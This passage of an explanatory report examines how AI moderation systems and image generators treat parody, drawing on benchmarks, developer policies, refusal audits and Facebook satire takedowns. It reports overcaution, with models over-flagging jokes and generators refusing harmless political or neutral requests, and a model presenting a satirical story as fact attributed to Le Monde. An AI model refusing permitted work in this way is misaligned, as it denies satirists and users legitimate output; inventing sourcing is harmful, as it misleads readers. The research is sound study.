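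The comparison between appearance and intention is more relevant to parody, since a parody can look harmful when its author means no harm. The models also did better on this comparison. When the two rules required different decisions, GPT-5.2 got both right for 41% to 78% of texts, depending on the collection, and Gemini for 54% to 75%. When the rules required the same decision, GPT-5.2 got both right for only 46% to 69%. The models did change their decisions when the rule changed, but sometimes on texts where the decision should have stayed the same.

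The models mostly flagged too much under the appearance rule and missed a lot under the intention rule. The over-flagged texts included mild, joking or quoted language, which Zhang and colleagues treated as safe. But the prompt exempted only expressions that were brief, mild, incidental or not central. It didn't mention jokes or quotations, and mentioning them might prevent some of the over-flagging. Under the intention rule, GPT-5.2 found only 33% of the Civil Comments texts whose authors expressed harmful intent, and Gemini found 25%. A parody exception based on purpose may therefore work poorly, because the model would have to identify people who only pretend to be joking.

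Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, found a related weakness in more than 20 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had the models judge 2,000 texts under four sets of rules, for settings such as an esports chat and a shopping site. The models had particular trouble when the rules became more permissive, and tended to fall back on their usual safety standards. A parody exception makes the rules more permissive, so a model with this weakness would keep removing parody after the operator had allowed it. A committee of three language models supplied most of the answers used to score the benchmark, and human experts decided only when all three disagreed.

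### SafePyramid and policies with many rules

A real policy contains many rules, and an exception may apply to only some of them. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can keep track of this. They built 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, in areas such as privacy, fraud and defamation, and wrote three policies for each. The first has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions, which can excuse a breach of another rule, and conditions, which can make another rule stricter, for a total of about 29. The third has a similar structure but uses invented terms, so that models can't rely on what they learned in training. A model passes a case only if it lists exactly the rules that the conversation broke.

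| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.4% | 29.6% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

OpenAI designed the last model to apply policies that its users write. The other six general models in the full test were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, Hunyuan-HY3-Preview, Qwen-3.6-Max-Preview, GLM-5.1 and Grok-4.3.

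These scores understate how well the models would do on a single decision. If errors were independent, a model that judged 96% of rules correctly would get all 16 right about half the time and all 29 right about 31% of the time. GPT-5.5's fall from 54.0% to 35.3% could therefore come entirely from having more rules to judge. The breakdown of errors by type is better evidence that exceptions are hard. In the second set of policies, exceptions were the largest source of errors for most models, although they made up only about a fifth of the rules.

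The researchers often traced these errors to a model applying an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, while overlooking other details that ruled it out. A forger who adds "parody" to the end of a long caption would benefit from this mistake. Even with independent rules, models sometimes attributed a statement to the chatbot when the chatbot was only reporting or denying it. A model that confuses reporting a claim with making it may also have trouble with imitation.

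Three changes improved the results on policies with exceptions:

- **Checking one rule at a time.** The share of cases in which GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B got every rule right rose from 2.0% to 42.3%, and GPT-5.5's rose from 35.3% to 51.5%. The researchers supplied the relevant parts of the policy with each rule, so the models no longer had to find them.
- **Letting the model work in stages.** On a smaller sample, Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 33.3% to 41.1% when it ran inside Claude Code, software that lets a model break up a task and check its own work. GPT-5.4 rose from 32.8% to 38.7% with the same software.
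- **Allowing more reasoning.** GPT-5.5 gained 5.5 points on a more lenient score when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to the highest setting.

The first change suits a parody exception well, because the operator already knows which ban the exception modifies. The operator could ask the model whether the post contains a realistic fake of a candidate and, separately, whether viewers would recognise it as parody. This takes more calls to the model, which add up over millions of posts.

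GPT-5.5 also refused to judge 7.9% of the cases, and the researchers left these out of its score. A platform would have to decide them some other way. Nobody has measured how well trained human moderators do on the same task. The answers treated as correct came from votes among language models, and experts who reviewed a sample agreed with over 90% of the answers they checked.

### CaseLaw and deciding from precedents

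An operator can also show the system earlier decisions instead of describing an exception. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind developed at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote. The system keeps a library of posts that moderators have judged. A model called NoteCap extracts the main claim, topic and most suspicious passages from each new post. A second model converts this summary into a list of numbers, which the system uses to retrieve the 16 most similar precedents. The new post gets the most common label among the precedents that are similar enough to it. If none are, the post goes to a person.

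To change the policy, moderators relabel the affected precedents. Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which expert moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They then added four exemptions, including ones for legal education and factual discussion of one individual. The exemptions changed the correct label of 10,000 posts without changing the posts. The table gives precision (the share of posts a system assigned to a given level that belonged there) and recall (the share of posts belonging to that level that the system found), averaged over the four levels.

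| System | Precision before | Recall before | Precision after | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt, no examples | 49.8% | 49.8% | 45.9% | 46.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 76.6% | 65.1% | 65.6% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% | 78.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 83.9% | 82.9% | 82.8% |

Class-RAG also retrieves earlier examples, but it passes them to a language model, which makes the final decision. CaseLaw lost less than two points when the exemptions were added, while Class-RAG and the fine-tuned model lost 11 to 14.

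This is the best result here for adapting to new exceptions, but it required a lot of human work. About 8,000 of the full library's 40,000 precedents needed new labels, if the relabeled posts were spread evenly. A platform introducing a parody exception would probably start with a small library, and with 1,000 precedents the average F1 was 64.0%, compared with 83.8% for the full library. The model in the first row, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, is much smaller than the leading models, so the test doesn't show that precedents beat a written policy given to a stronger model.

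The exemptions also differ from a parody exception because a moderator can usually tell from a post itself whether it offers legal education. Under any one version of the policy, each post had a single correct label, and the system never had to label two posts with the same video differently. It could in principle do so, because it takes in the title and text as well as the images and sound. Moderators could store Kohls's post as permitted and a forger's copy as forbidden.

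But those two precedents would be nearly identical, and a new copy of the video might retrieve both. When Lu and colleagues filled three-quarters of the library with near-duplicates, F1 fell from 83.8% to 69.5%, which they attribute to the loss of variety. A library for parody would need many near-duplicates with opposite labels. CaseLaw might still classify the copy correctly if NoteCap kept the decisive words from the caption, but nobody has tested this.

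### Newer models

None of these tests includes the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The slur audit appeared in November 2026 but used GPT-4o and other models from 2024. The newest model in the study of the three rules was GPT-5.2, and the newest in SafePyramid were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Lu and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol, but only to summarise posts in place of NoteCap, not to apply a written policy.

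Newer models will probably follow long policies better, given how much GPT-5.5 gained from extra reasoning. Improvement on the slurs is harder to predict, because the post often lacks the necessary information about the speaker. Repeating the audit would take only 300 posts and two prompts. With as little effort, an operator could run matched pairs with and without the parody clause to find out whether the clause protects the parodies or just makes the model more lenient.

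## Deciding whether to generate a parody on request

Language models also apply written rules to requests, before an AI tool makes a picture, video or text. In ChatGPT's image tool, a language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policy. A second model, trained to reason about "prompt intent", then checks all the generator's inputs and the finished picture, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026).

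The developer has to decide before the file has a caption or an audience, so one decision covers all of its later uses. Even an honest request from Kohls would have produced the file that Musk posted without a parody notice. But the developer can also change the file itself, which platforms rarely do. The developer could draw Harris as a cartoon or print "PARODY" across the picture, and anyone who reposted the file would repost the cartoon or notice too.

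A wrongful refusal does less harm than a wrongful takedown in one respect, because the satirist can try another tool or hire an impressionist, although a forger can do the same. A wrongful refusal is also harder for outsiders to notice, since nothing disappears from public view.

### What a claim of parody is worth

Suppose 1,000 people ask a tool for a realistic fake of a politician, 900 of them for parody and 100 to deceive. At first the tool ignores stated purposes, and half of the satirists but only a tenth of the forgers happen to mention parody. Forgers make 10 of the 460 requests that mention parody, or about 2%, and 90 of the 540 that don't, or about 17%, so mentioning parody looks like useful evidence of intent.

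If a developer grants requests that mention parody and refuses the rest, everyone who wants a picture has a reason to mention parody. If 10% of all requests come from forgers, then once everyone mentions parody, 10% of the parody claims also come from forgers, and the claim no longer helps the developer identify them.

A forger can claim in a request that the content is parody without weakening the deception, because that claim, unlike a satire label, doesn't appear in the output, where viewers may read it.

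Parts of the request that shape the output are better evidence. A forger who wants a believable leak has little use for confessions as absurd as those in Kohls's script. The user's earlier requests may also help. Google uses automated systems and human review to look for signs of misuse, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page.

A developer that simply trusts the claim gives satirists everything they ask for, and gives forgers the same if they are willing to lie.

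### What the developers' rules forbid

No major developer's written rule relies solely on the user's claim that a request is for parody. The table compares OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026); Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024); the acceptable use policy (2026) of SpaceXSI, which runs the chatbot Grok; Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* for its image generator; and Luma AI's *Content Policy* for its video generator.

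| Developer | What the rule forbids | What the decision turns on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Using a likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity" | Consent and the effect on viewers |
| Google | Impersonating someone "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive" | Purpose and disclosure |
| SpaceXSI | "Deceptively impersonating a real person" or "portraying them in a false light" | Deception, and how the output portrays the person |
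| Midjourney | "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures" | Who is depicted, and how |
| Luma AI | Content designed to "impersonate political figures" | Purpose and who is depicted |

The policies of OpenAI, Google, SpaceXSI and Midjourney don't exempt parody by name. Google comes closest, since it "may make exceptions" for artistic and other reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. According to Google's *We’re updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the update that added this language didn't change how Google enforced the rules. OpenAI can also grant exceptions, but only case by case to specific partners, which excludes ordinary satirists.

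Google's rule would probably allow the Harris video, because Kohls disclosed the parody and said he didn't mean to deceive anyone. But he wrote that disclosure in a caption after making the video, so a tool applying the rule would have had to predict whether he would add one. OpenAI's rule would probably forbid the video whatever his purpose, since Harris hadn't consented and people could mistake the cloned voice for hers. OpenAI's rule is more permissive of caricature, which doesn't confuse anyone about authenticity.

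SpaceXSI's ban on deceptive impersonation wouldn't cover an honest parody, but its "false light" clause might, because the video attributes confessions to Harris that she never made. Midjourney forbids images made "to try to influence the outcome of an election", which is often what a political satirist wants to do.

Likeness matters less for text. A spoof press release copies nobody's face or voice, so the relevant clauses in OpenAI's policy are those on deceit, impersonation and political campaigning. The campaigning clause depends partly on how people will use the text. For example, OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* lets a campaign use ChatGPT to help draft a speech that a person will deliver.

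These rules bind users even when the software doesn't enforce them. Midjourney warns that a request its filters allow may still break its rules. But what a satirist can actually make depends on how developers build the tools.

### Refusing to depict certain people

The simplest restriction is a list of people the tool won't show. By 2023, Midjourney had banned images of Chinese president Xi Jinping, the only world leader on its list at the time. Its founder, David Holz, explained, "we just want to minimize drama," and said that political satire in China could endanger users there, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023). In March 2024, Midjourney also started blocking fake images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, according to Associated Press tests reported in PBS's *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election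 looms* (2024).

A list of people the tool won't depict treats all users alike, and nobody has to guess a user's purpose. If it works, forgers can't use the tool to fake anyone on the list, though they can still fake a local candidate who isn't on it. Satirists lose every picture of the listed people, including ones no viewer would believe, and the list is likely to include the people they most want to mock. It also blocks harmless pictures that aren't satire. For example, Midjourney refused a reporter's request for a picture of Biden and Trump shaking hands, according to GZERO's *Midjourney quiets down politics*.

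A milder approach is to remove the name instead of refusing the request. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, found that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 rewrote requests before making the picture. It changed a request for Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, to one for "a Caucasian male politician". Only 1% of the rewritten requests still contained a political figure's name. A satirist would get a picture, but it would not mock a specific person.

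Filters can also restrict satirists in some countries more than in others. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found that almost all the requests DALL-E 3 refused were political, particularly ones about non-Western and often undemocratic countries. The researchers counted a request as refused only after up to 25 failed attempts.

### Asking the person depicted

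OpenAI's video app Sora, which closed in April 2026, instead let users record their own face and voice as a "character", decide who could use it, and withdraw permission at any time. The app tried to block depictions of public figures who hadn't created a character, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026).

This protects people well if the block works, but it gives the target of a parody a veto, and few politicians will agree to be ridiculed. For photographs of friends and family, Sora relied on users to attest that everyone pictured had consented. A dishonest user can easily make that claim too, although the developer can at least hold the user responsible for it later.

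An opt-out policy gives satirists more freedom. In 2025, ChatGPT's image generator allowed images of many public figures by default, and those who objected had to fill in a form, according to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025). Satirists can depict a public figure until that person objects, but the politicians who most dislike being mocked have the most reason to opt out.

OpenAI has struggled to decide how far consent should extend. In October 2025 it paused Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful ones. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After 'Disrespectful' Videos* (2025) reports that the company acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but concluded that public figures and their families should have the final say. Applied consistently, that principle would let heirs block parodies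 of a dead politician.

### Making the picture less realistic

A developer can also fulfill the request with an image that nobody would mistake for a photograph. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that ChatGPT consistently answered requests for scenes of election fraud with cartoons in October 2026, though it had occasionally produced realistic fakes earlier that year. The Brennan Center, the law and policy institute where Ahmed works, tested several AI tools during the year.

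OpenAI trains some of its models to make substitutions like this. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports results on requests designed to produce forbidden images. Before the final filters, 22.0% of the pictures from the standard mode of an earlier version broke OpenAI's policy, compared with 6.7% in a mode that reasons first and tries to turn a risky request into a safe picture.

Caricaturists lose little if their parodies can't be realistic. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, has posted AI videos of a cartoonishly oafish JD Vance, and more realism wouldn't obviously make them funnier. Kohls would lose a lot, because his joke depended on copying a real advertisement and a real voice. A forger would lose even more, because a cartoon of ballot fraud is useless as evidence that the fraud happened, though it can still spread the false story to people who already believe it.

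### Putting a visible mark in the output

Satirists can keep a parody realistic and still label it, either in the picture or on the soundtrack. If Kohls's video had shown the word "PARODY" throughout, the label would also have appeared in Musk's repost, which drew almost 130 million views. The label needn't mention parody, because a visible notice that a clip is AI-generated also makes it harder to pass off as a genuine recording.

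Many Sora videos had a moving watermark with the creator's name. In the Brennan Center's first tests, one version of ChatGPT declined to make a fake Homeland Security memo but offered to make one marked "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE". Google's Gemini put a visible watermark on its images in the spring of 2026 but no longer did so in October, Ahmed reports.

Developers now seem to put most of their effort into machine-readable marks, which are watermarks or metadata that let software tell that AI made a file. ChatGPT's images carry both, and some laws require such marks. The marks help platforms attach AI labels, but they are invisible to viewers.

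A visible mark weakens some satire more than others because, as EFF argued about parody accounts, a deadpan joke may depend on a moment of confusion. SpaceXSI forbids removing the mark. A forger may still try, but someone who has removed it can hardly claim later that its absence was an oversight.

Marking pictures also gives the developer a better way to learn a user's purpose than asking. The developer could offer every user either a realistic picture with a visible notice or an unmarked cartoon. Most satirists could use one of these, while a forger would want neither. Users who reject both aren't necessarily forgers, since some satirists need realism without a notice, but rejecting both at least means going without a picture.

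### What audits of the generators found

The largest audit measured how often image generators refused to make political pictures. Greene and colleagues took 200 news headlines about eight American politicians and had GPT-4o turn each into two differently worded requests for a photograph. They sent all 400 requests to three generators every week from August to November 2024. DALL-E 3 blocked 17.04% of the requests, Stability AI's generator blocked 14.76%, and StarryAI's blocked none.

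The averages hide a sudden change at Stability AI, which blocked almost nothing until late October, then about 64% of requests, and returned to its old behaviour two weeks after the election. During the stricter period it blocked 96% of requests about people on the presidential tickets. Greene and colleagues found no clear change in its policy that would explain this. DALL-E 3's rate was steadier, but when it blocked one wording of a request, it blocked the other only 25% of the time. A satirist's chances depended heavily on the week, the tool and the phrasing, which have little to do with whether the picture would deceive anyone.

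By October 2025, refusals had become less common on some tools. The Tow Center, a journalism research group, asked six generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest. Grok accepted every request, and Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift. ChatGPT allowed about half, and Sora blocked anyone who hadn't opted in, CJR reports.

Every tool the Brennan Center tested between February and August 2026 produced convincing fakes, such as a person stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box. The Center repeated its spring tests on six image generators in October and found that only one company had made real safety improvements (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election*). Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text.

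OpenAI's own figures look much better. On political requests designed to break its rules, the stronger of its two newest image models produced a safe picture 90.4% of the time. The filters blocked 9.2%, and 0.35% led to a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. These percentages fit one failure in 282 requests. The previous version would have had three, so the newer model's advantage may be luck.

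Yet in the same autumn, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new generator made images conveying false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The tests used different requests and defined failure differently. OpenAI counted images that broke its policy, while NewsGuard counted images that conveyed a false claim, which an image can do without breaking the policy.

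None of these figures measures how often generators refuse honest parody. Greene and colleagues used news headlines, the Tow Center asked for ordinary protest scenes, and OpenAI chose requests it wanted its system to stop. Generators do refuse requests unnecessarily on other subjects. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), which covers stereotypes about race, religion and jobs, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, including some neutral ones, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned none for only 0.3%.

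Some safety tests treat satire as a harm. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, includes caricatures and "parody figures" of political leaders among its risky content. OpenAI's system card lists religious satire among the things its safeguards should protect against. If a developer scored its filters by these categories, refusing more caricatures and other parody would improve its measured safety.

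## Parody removed and deception let through

A satirist may never tell anyone that a generator refused a request, but somebody usually complains when a platform takes down a published joke or bans its author. A few of these disputes have left detailed records, which help explain how the mistakes happen but not how often, because no major platform appears to publish an error rate for satire. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* reports that users filed more than 7.3 million appeals on Facebook and Instagram in February 2024, but that figure covers every policy, and an appeal shows only that a user disagreed with a decision.

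### The "two buttons" meme

On 24 December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States posted a comment containing a version of a popular cartoon in which a sweating character must choose between two red buttons. A Turkish flag replaced the character's face. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it". A thinking-face emoji preceded the picture. A user in Sri Lanka reported the comment as hate speech, and Facebook removed it the same day, according to the Oversight Board's *"Two buttons" meme* decision.

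Human moderators, not software, made this mistake. Two of them reviewed the comment within a short time and both thought it broke the rules, but the first chose the rule against hate speech and the second chose the rule against cruel and insensitive content, which covers mockery of victims. Facebook told the user that the comment had broken the cruelty rule. After the user appealed, the company upheld the removal under the hate speech rule without mentioning the change, so the user was still arguing against a reason that Facebook had dropped.

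Facebook argued that the second button called Armenians terrorists, which its hate speech rule forbade. The rule let people repeat hateful statements to condemn them, but only if they made that intention clear. Facebook thought the sweating character could be either condemning or embracing the two statements.

A majority of the Board disagreed because people usually put two options on this meme's buttons to expose a contradiction, not to endorse either one. The flag identified the target as the Turkish government, and the majority understood the user to be accusing it of both denying the genocide and justifying it. The emoji, which people often use sarcastically, supported that reading.

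Facebook had therefore missed the meaning of a familiar format. This differs from the problem with the Harris video, where the same file appeared in posts with different captions. Here, the moderators could see the whole comment but needed background knowledge to understand it. Current language models were probably trained on many versions of this meme, so they may be less likely to make this mistake.

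The minority on the Board still thought the user might agree with the statements, and argued that when satire isn't obvious, its author should make the target explicit. The majority replied that satire loses some of its effect if people have to declare their intent. Calling the removal an error therefore depends on siding with the majority. The members reached these views after commissioning outside research and receiving 23 public comments, which is far more help than any moderator gets.

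On 20 May 2021, the Board ordered Facebook to restore the comment, according to *Oversight Board tells Facebook to reinstate Armenian Genocide content* (2021). The correction had taken 147 days, and few people were likely to return to the comment thread by then.

The case also revealed that Facebook had an exception for satire that it hadn't included in its public rules. It had dropped a broader exception for humour in response to a civil rights audit, and told the Board that defining what people find funny "was not operational for Facebook's at-scale enforcement". The narrower exception covered irony, exaggeration, mockery or absurdity intended to criticise people, behaviour or opinions. Users who didn't know about it would have been unlikely to rely on it in an appeal.

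The Board asked Facebook to publish the exception and give moderators enough time and local expertise to assess satire. In Meta's *Case on a comment related to the Armenian people*, the company agreed to publish it and to give regional and specialist teams a new framework for judging satire. But it said it couldn't immediately extend this to all its moderators. Escalating more possible satire could slow reviews and compete with cases involving the most severe harm.

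### Satire accounts banned in 2026

Facebook removed the page of the Daily Mash, a British satirical site with a million followers on the platform, on 1 February 2026. *No joke* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the ban followed alleged breaches in three posts. One was an article about getting through the Jubilee that mentioned drugs in two paragraphs, and another joked about women being allowed to take cocaine if it ruined their lives. Facebook apparently interpreted the posts as "oblique attempts to sell drugs". The page was still missing on 22 May.

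It isn't clear whether a person or a program mistook the Daily Mash's jokes for offers of drugs. The publisher's identity would have been strong evidence that the posts were jokes, since a dealer is unlikely to advertise through a long-running comedy site. An exception for parody in the rule on deception wouldn't have helped, because Facebook was applying a different rule. Satirists joke about drugs, violence and sex as well as politicians, so an operator that wants to protect satire needs to consider it under the rules on those subjects too.

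The Daily Mash case also shows that counting mistaken decisions can understate the harm. An audit might record three misread posts, but the publisher lost its entire page and its connection to a million followers.

Instagram banned the Westwood Enabler, a satirical newspaper run by UCLA students, on 18 February. The account had nearly 10,000 followers, and some posts had received up to 40,000 likes. Velasco (2026) reported in the student newspaper, the Daily Bruin, that the Enabler's editor said the ban came without warning or a clear reason, so the editors couldn't know whether Instagram had misread a joke or objected to something else. The case is therefore weaker evidence of a problem with satire than the Daily Mash's, but it shows how hard it is for users to identify such a problem.

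A satirist can also lose an account through an error that has nothing to do with humour. According to *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake in the summer of 2026, and AI often decided the appeals too. A second automated review that applies the same policy to the same post in much the same way is likely to repeat the mistake, so it is most useful when it has information the first one lacked.

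Meta corrects some moderation mistakes because a case reaches the Oversight Board. In one case, Meta restored a satirical Instagram post and admitted that it had been wrong to remove it. The Board concluded that the case "highlights Meta’s shortcomings in accurately identifying satirical content".

### Claims of satire as cover

Missed deceptions are harder to document because someone has to establish what the poster intended. Enarsson (2025) warns in *The Disinformation Dilemma* of a "satire loophole" that lets people spread manipulative content and then defend it as a joke. She distinguishes satire, meant to entertain and provoke, from disinformation, meant to deceive or "strongly" sway its audience.

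The part about swaying people is too broad for campaign parody, since satirists often hope to change votes. Critics may reply that a spoof changes votes partly because some voters believe it. The same spoof can persuade people who get the joke and mislead people who don't.

Enarsson looks for guidance in the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. The Court has never directly decided how satire relates to disinformation, but it has considered several people's claims that they were joking or acting in good faith.

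In *Yevstifeyev and Others v. Russia* (2024), the disputed video portrayed gay adoptive parents. Its makers were responding to an anti-gay video that a pro-government website had published as part of a political campaign. The Court considered their video a parody of that one, not an attack on gay people. Someone who didn't know about the original video could easily miss this. But a moderator who accepted a parody defence without checking for an original would be easy to deceive.

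The Court was less receptive in *Z.B. v. France* (2021). A man had sent his three-year-old nephew to nursery school in a T-shirt with slogans about terrorism, and said it was a joke. The Court upheld his conviction because France could legitimately prevent the glorification of mass violence. It didn't need to find that he was lying. This approach works when the harm doesn't depend on anyone being deceived, but it is less useful for a fake campaign advertisement, where the harm depends largely on whether viewers believe it.

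*Staniszewski v. Poland* (2021) is closer to electoral deception, although it didn't involve satire. A journalist claimed that a mayor had chosen a village for a festival only to win support before an election. The only basis he gave was that the information came from public sources. The Court allowed the restriction on his speech because he hadn't acted in good faith or taken enough care to check his claim. The Court could examine what he had done before publishing, whereas a moderator judging an anonymous meme may not know who made it.

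These cases suggest that a claim of satire should prompt an operator to look for evidence, such as the work being mocked or the poster's statements elsewhere. If the operator rejects every claim it can't verify, satirists without a known publisher or a long record will suffer most.

### Satire that loses its source

Satire can also mislead people when its maker is honest. Donald Trump, for example, reportedly took a Babylon Bee article for news and shared it. Enarsson notes that deepfakes easily lose their labels as people share the files. Humorous memes about COVID-19 vaccines could contribute to disinformation campaigns even if people shared them only to be funny.

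In these cases, the copy is missing its source or the label that the source supplied. A moderator who sees only the copy may have no reason to suspect that it began as a joke. Knowing the source can help the moderator recognise that someone is passing off a joke as news, though it doesn't excuse the copy.

The European Court has sometimes been optimistic about what readers will understand. In *Nikowitz and Verlagsgruppe News GmbH v. Austria*, an Austrian court had worried that an unfocused reader might miss the satire in an article about an injured athlete. The European Court thought the average reader would recognise it, and pointed to the headings and the caption beside the athlete's photograph. Someone who copied only a quotation from the article would leave out the headings and caption the Court relied on. Enarsson doubts that the average-reader standard transfers easily to social media,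 where people scroll quickly and see the same content in many settings.

### When AI systems repeat satire as fact

A language model, like a reader, can mistake satire for fact when it appears without its source. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Phare*, as part of a larger safety benchmark. They collected material from satirical sites, including The Onion, France's Le Gorafi and Spain's El Mundo Today, and from forums with ironic or misleading posts. They turned it into 876 test prompts (318 in English, 401 in French and 157 in Spanish).

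The prompts were written as if the satirical stories were serious. One was a question about which country planned to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National, a far-right party, won the elections. In the example of a wrong answer, the model named Italy and described a confidential agreement between the French president and the Italian prime minister. It attributed the satirical story to "reports from Le Monde and other news outlets".

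A model passed if it rejected the false premise, didn't recognise the event, or made clear that its answer was satirical. If the question was reasonable and only the original answer was a joke, the model only had to avoid presenting the joke as true. Asked for the second most common cause of death in the US, a model would fail if it said yoga but could pass with another wrong answer. The test therefore measures whether models repeat or go along with satire, not whether their answers are otherwise accurate.

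Le Jeune and colleagues tested 17 models with ordinary instructions and with instructions to answer briefly. Asking for brevity made 11 of the models significantly worse at resisting the false stories, by up to 20%. A likely reason is that rejecting a false premise takes more words than answering the question. GPT-4o was affected, but the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no significant change, so the problem wasn't confined to smaller models.

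Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. Their verdicts matched human judgments on 94.9% of 99 answers the researchers checked. Language-model judges tend to prefer longer answers, which could have exaggerated the effect of brevity. Le Jeune and colleagues therefore checked 50 answers under each type of instruction and found three grading errors in each group. The equal counts are reassuring, but the samples were too small to rule out a modest bias.

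The results don't show why the models failed. A model may have learned a satirical story during training without retaining that it was satire. Or it may have learned nothing about the story and made up details to fit the question. The question about France assumed that some country had a plan, so a model that answered without challenging that premise could be wrong in either case.

Newer models didn't clearly solve the problem. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (December 2025) found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were little or no better than their predecessors at resisting hallucination, the tendency to state false information. Models designed to reason before answering were better at correcting explicit false claims, but they had no statistically significant advantage when the falsehood was a premise of the question. These results are only indirect evidence of how well current systems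 handle satire, because they concern misinformation in general and the companies have since released newer flagship models.

Moderating a post also differs from answering a question from memory, because a moderation system can receive the whole article and its publisher's name, which would make many of these jokes easier to recognise. Without that information, failing to recognise satire could lead to either type of error. A model that classified the story as accurate news might allow a deceptive copy, while one that classified it as false but not as satire might remove the honest original.

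### Why both errors are likely under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate while also protecting freedom of expression. The accompanying code of conduct on disinformation excludes satire and parody from its definition. Enarsson considers this too simple, because a platform must decide what counts as satire before it can apply the exclusion.

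She expects platforms to make mistakes in both directions. Moderators or software may mistake satire for disinformation and remove it. A platform that fears removing too much may leave up harmful disinformation because it looks like satire. One platform can easily make both mistakes, since a cautious rule about drugs won't necessarily help the platform identify fake political videos.

Enarsson's argument is legal and practical, and she doesn't measure either error. She reports that software alone made 52% of moderation decisions on these large platforms in the first half of 2025. This shows how much the platforms depend on automation, but not how accurate it is or how many decisions involved satire.

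The Act's focus on risk creates another difficulty. The European Court can take years to consider one person's intent, while a platform has to handle huge numbers of posts by people it knows little about. Enarsson suggests that when a platform assesses risk, a post's reach and the risk that it belongs to a disinformation campaign may matter more than intent. Reach is much easier to measure than intent, but good jokes also spread widely, so a platform that removed posts for their reach would remove the most successful satire. Platforms would do better to use reach to decide which posts to review carefully.

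Enarsson also thinks that human moderators are generally better than software at interpreting irony, intent and cultural references. That is plausible, but both moderators in the "two buttons" case missed the satire. Human review helps only if the reviewers have the necessary knowledge and enough time to use it.

### Why changing the threshold isn't enough

An operator that receives too many complaints about one type of error can change the score at which it removes posts. Suppose a platform has 800 permitted parodies and 200 deceptive posts, and a classifier scores each one for deception. The results might look like this:

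| Remove posts scoring above | False removals | Missed deceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16 | 140 |
| 0.7 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 240 | 30 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 catches 60 more deceptive posts but also removes 64 more parodies. The classifier scored both groups between 0.7 and 0.9, so changing the threshold can't reduce both errors at once.

To reduce both errors, the operator has to make the scores of parodies and deceptive posts overlap less. The documented cases suggest information that could help. An explanation of the meme would have helped with the "two buttons" comment, and the publisher's identity should have helped with the Daily Mash. For copied satire, the system could search for an earlier version and compare how each poster presented it. If such additions cut false removals to 40 and missed deceptions to 50 at a threshold of 0.7, the operator would have improved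 the classifier's decisions instead of trading one error for the other.

People can also review the uncertain posts. Suppose the platform automatically removes posts that score above 0.9, allows those below 0.5, and sends the rest to moderators. The moderators would review 224 parodies and 110 deceptive posts, about a third of the total. If they judged 85% of each group correctly, the platform would wrongly remove about 50 parodies and miss about 47 deceptive posts, compared with 80 of each at the automatic threshold of 0.7.

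But if the moderators were right only 70% of the time, the platform would make about 83 false removals and miss 63 deceptions. Satirists would be slightly worse off than under the automatic threshold, even though the platform had paid people to review 334 posts. An operator should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy on satire before assuming that more human review will protect satirists.

The operator can also limit the damage from remaining errors. If Facebook had hidden only the three disputed Daily Mash posts, it would still have misread the jokes, but the site would have kept its page and its million followers while it appealed.

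## What labels do to viewers

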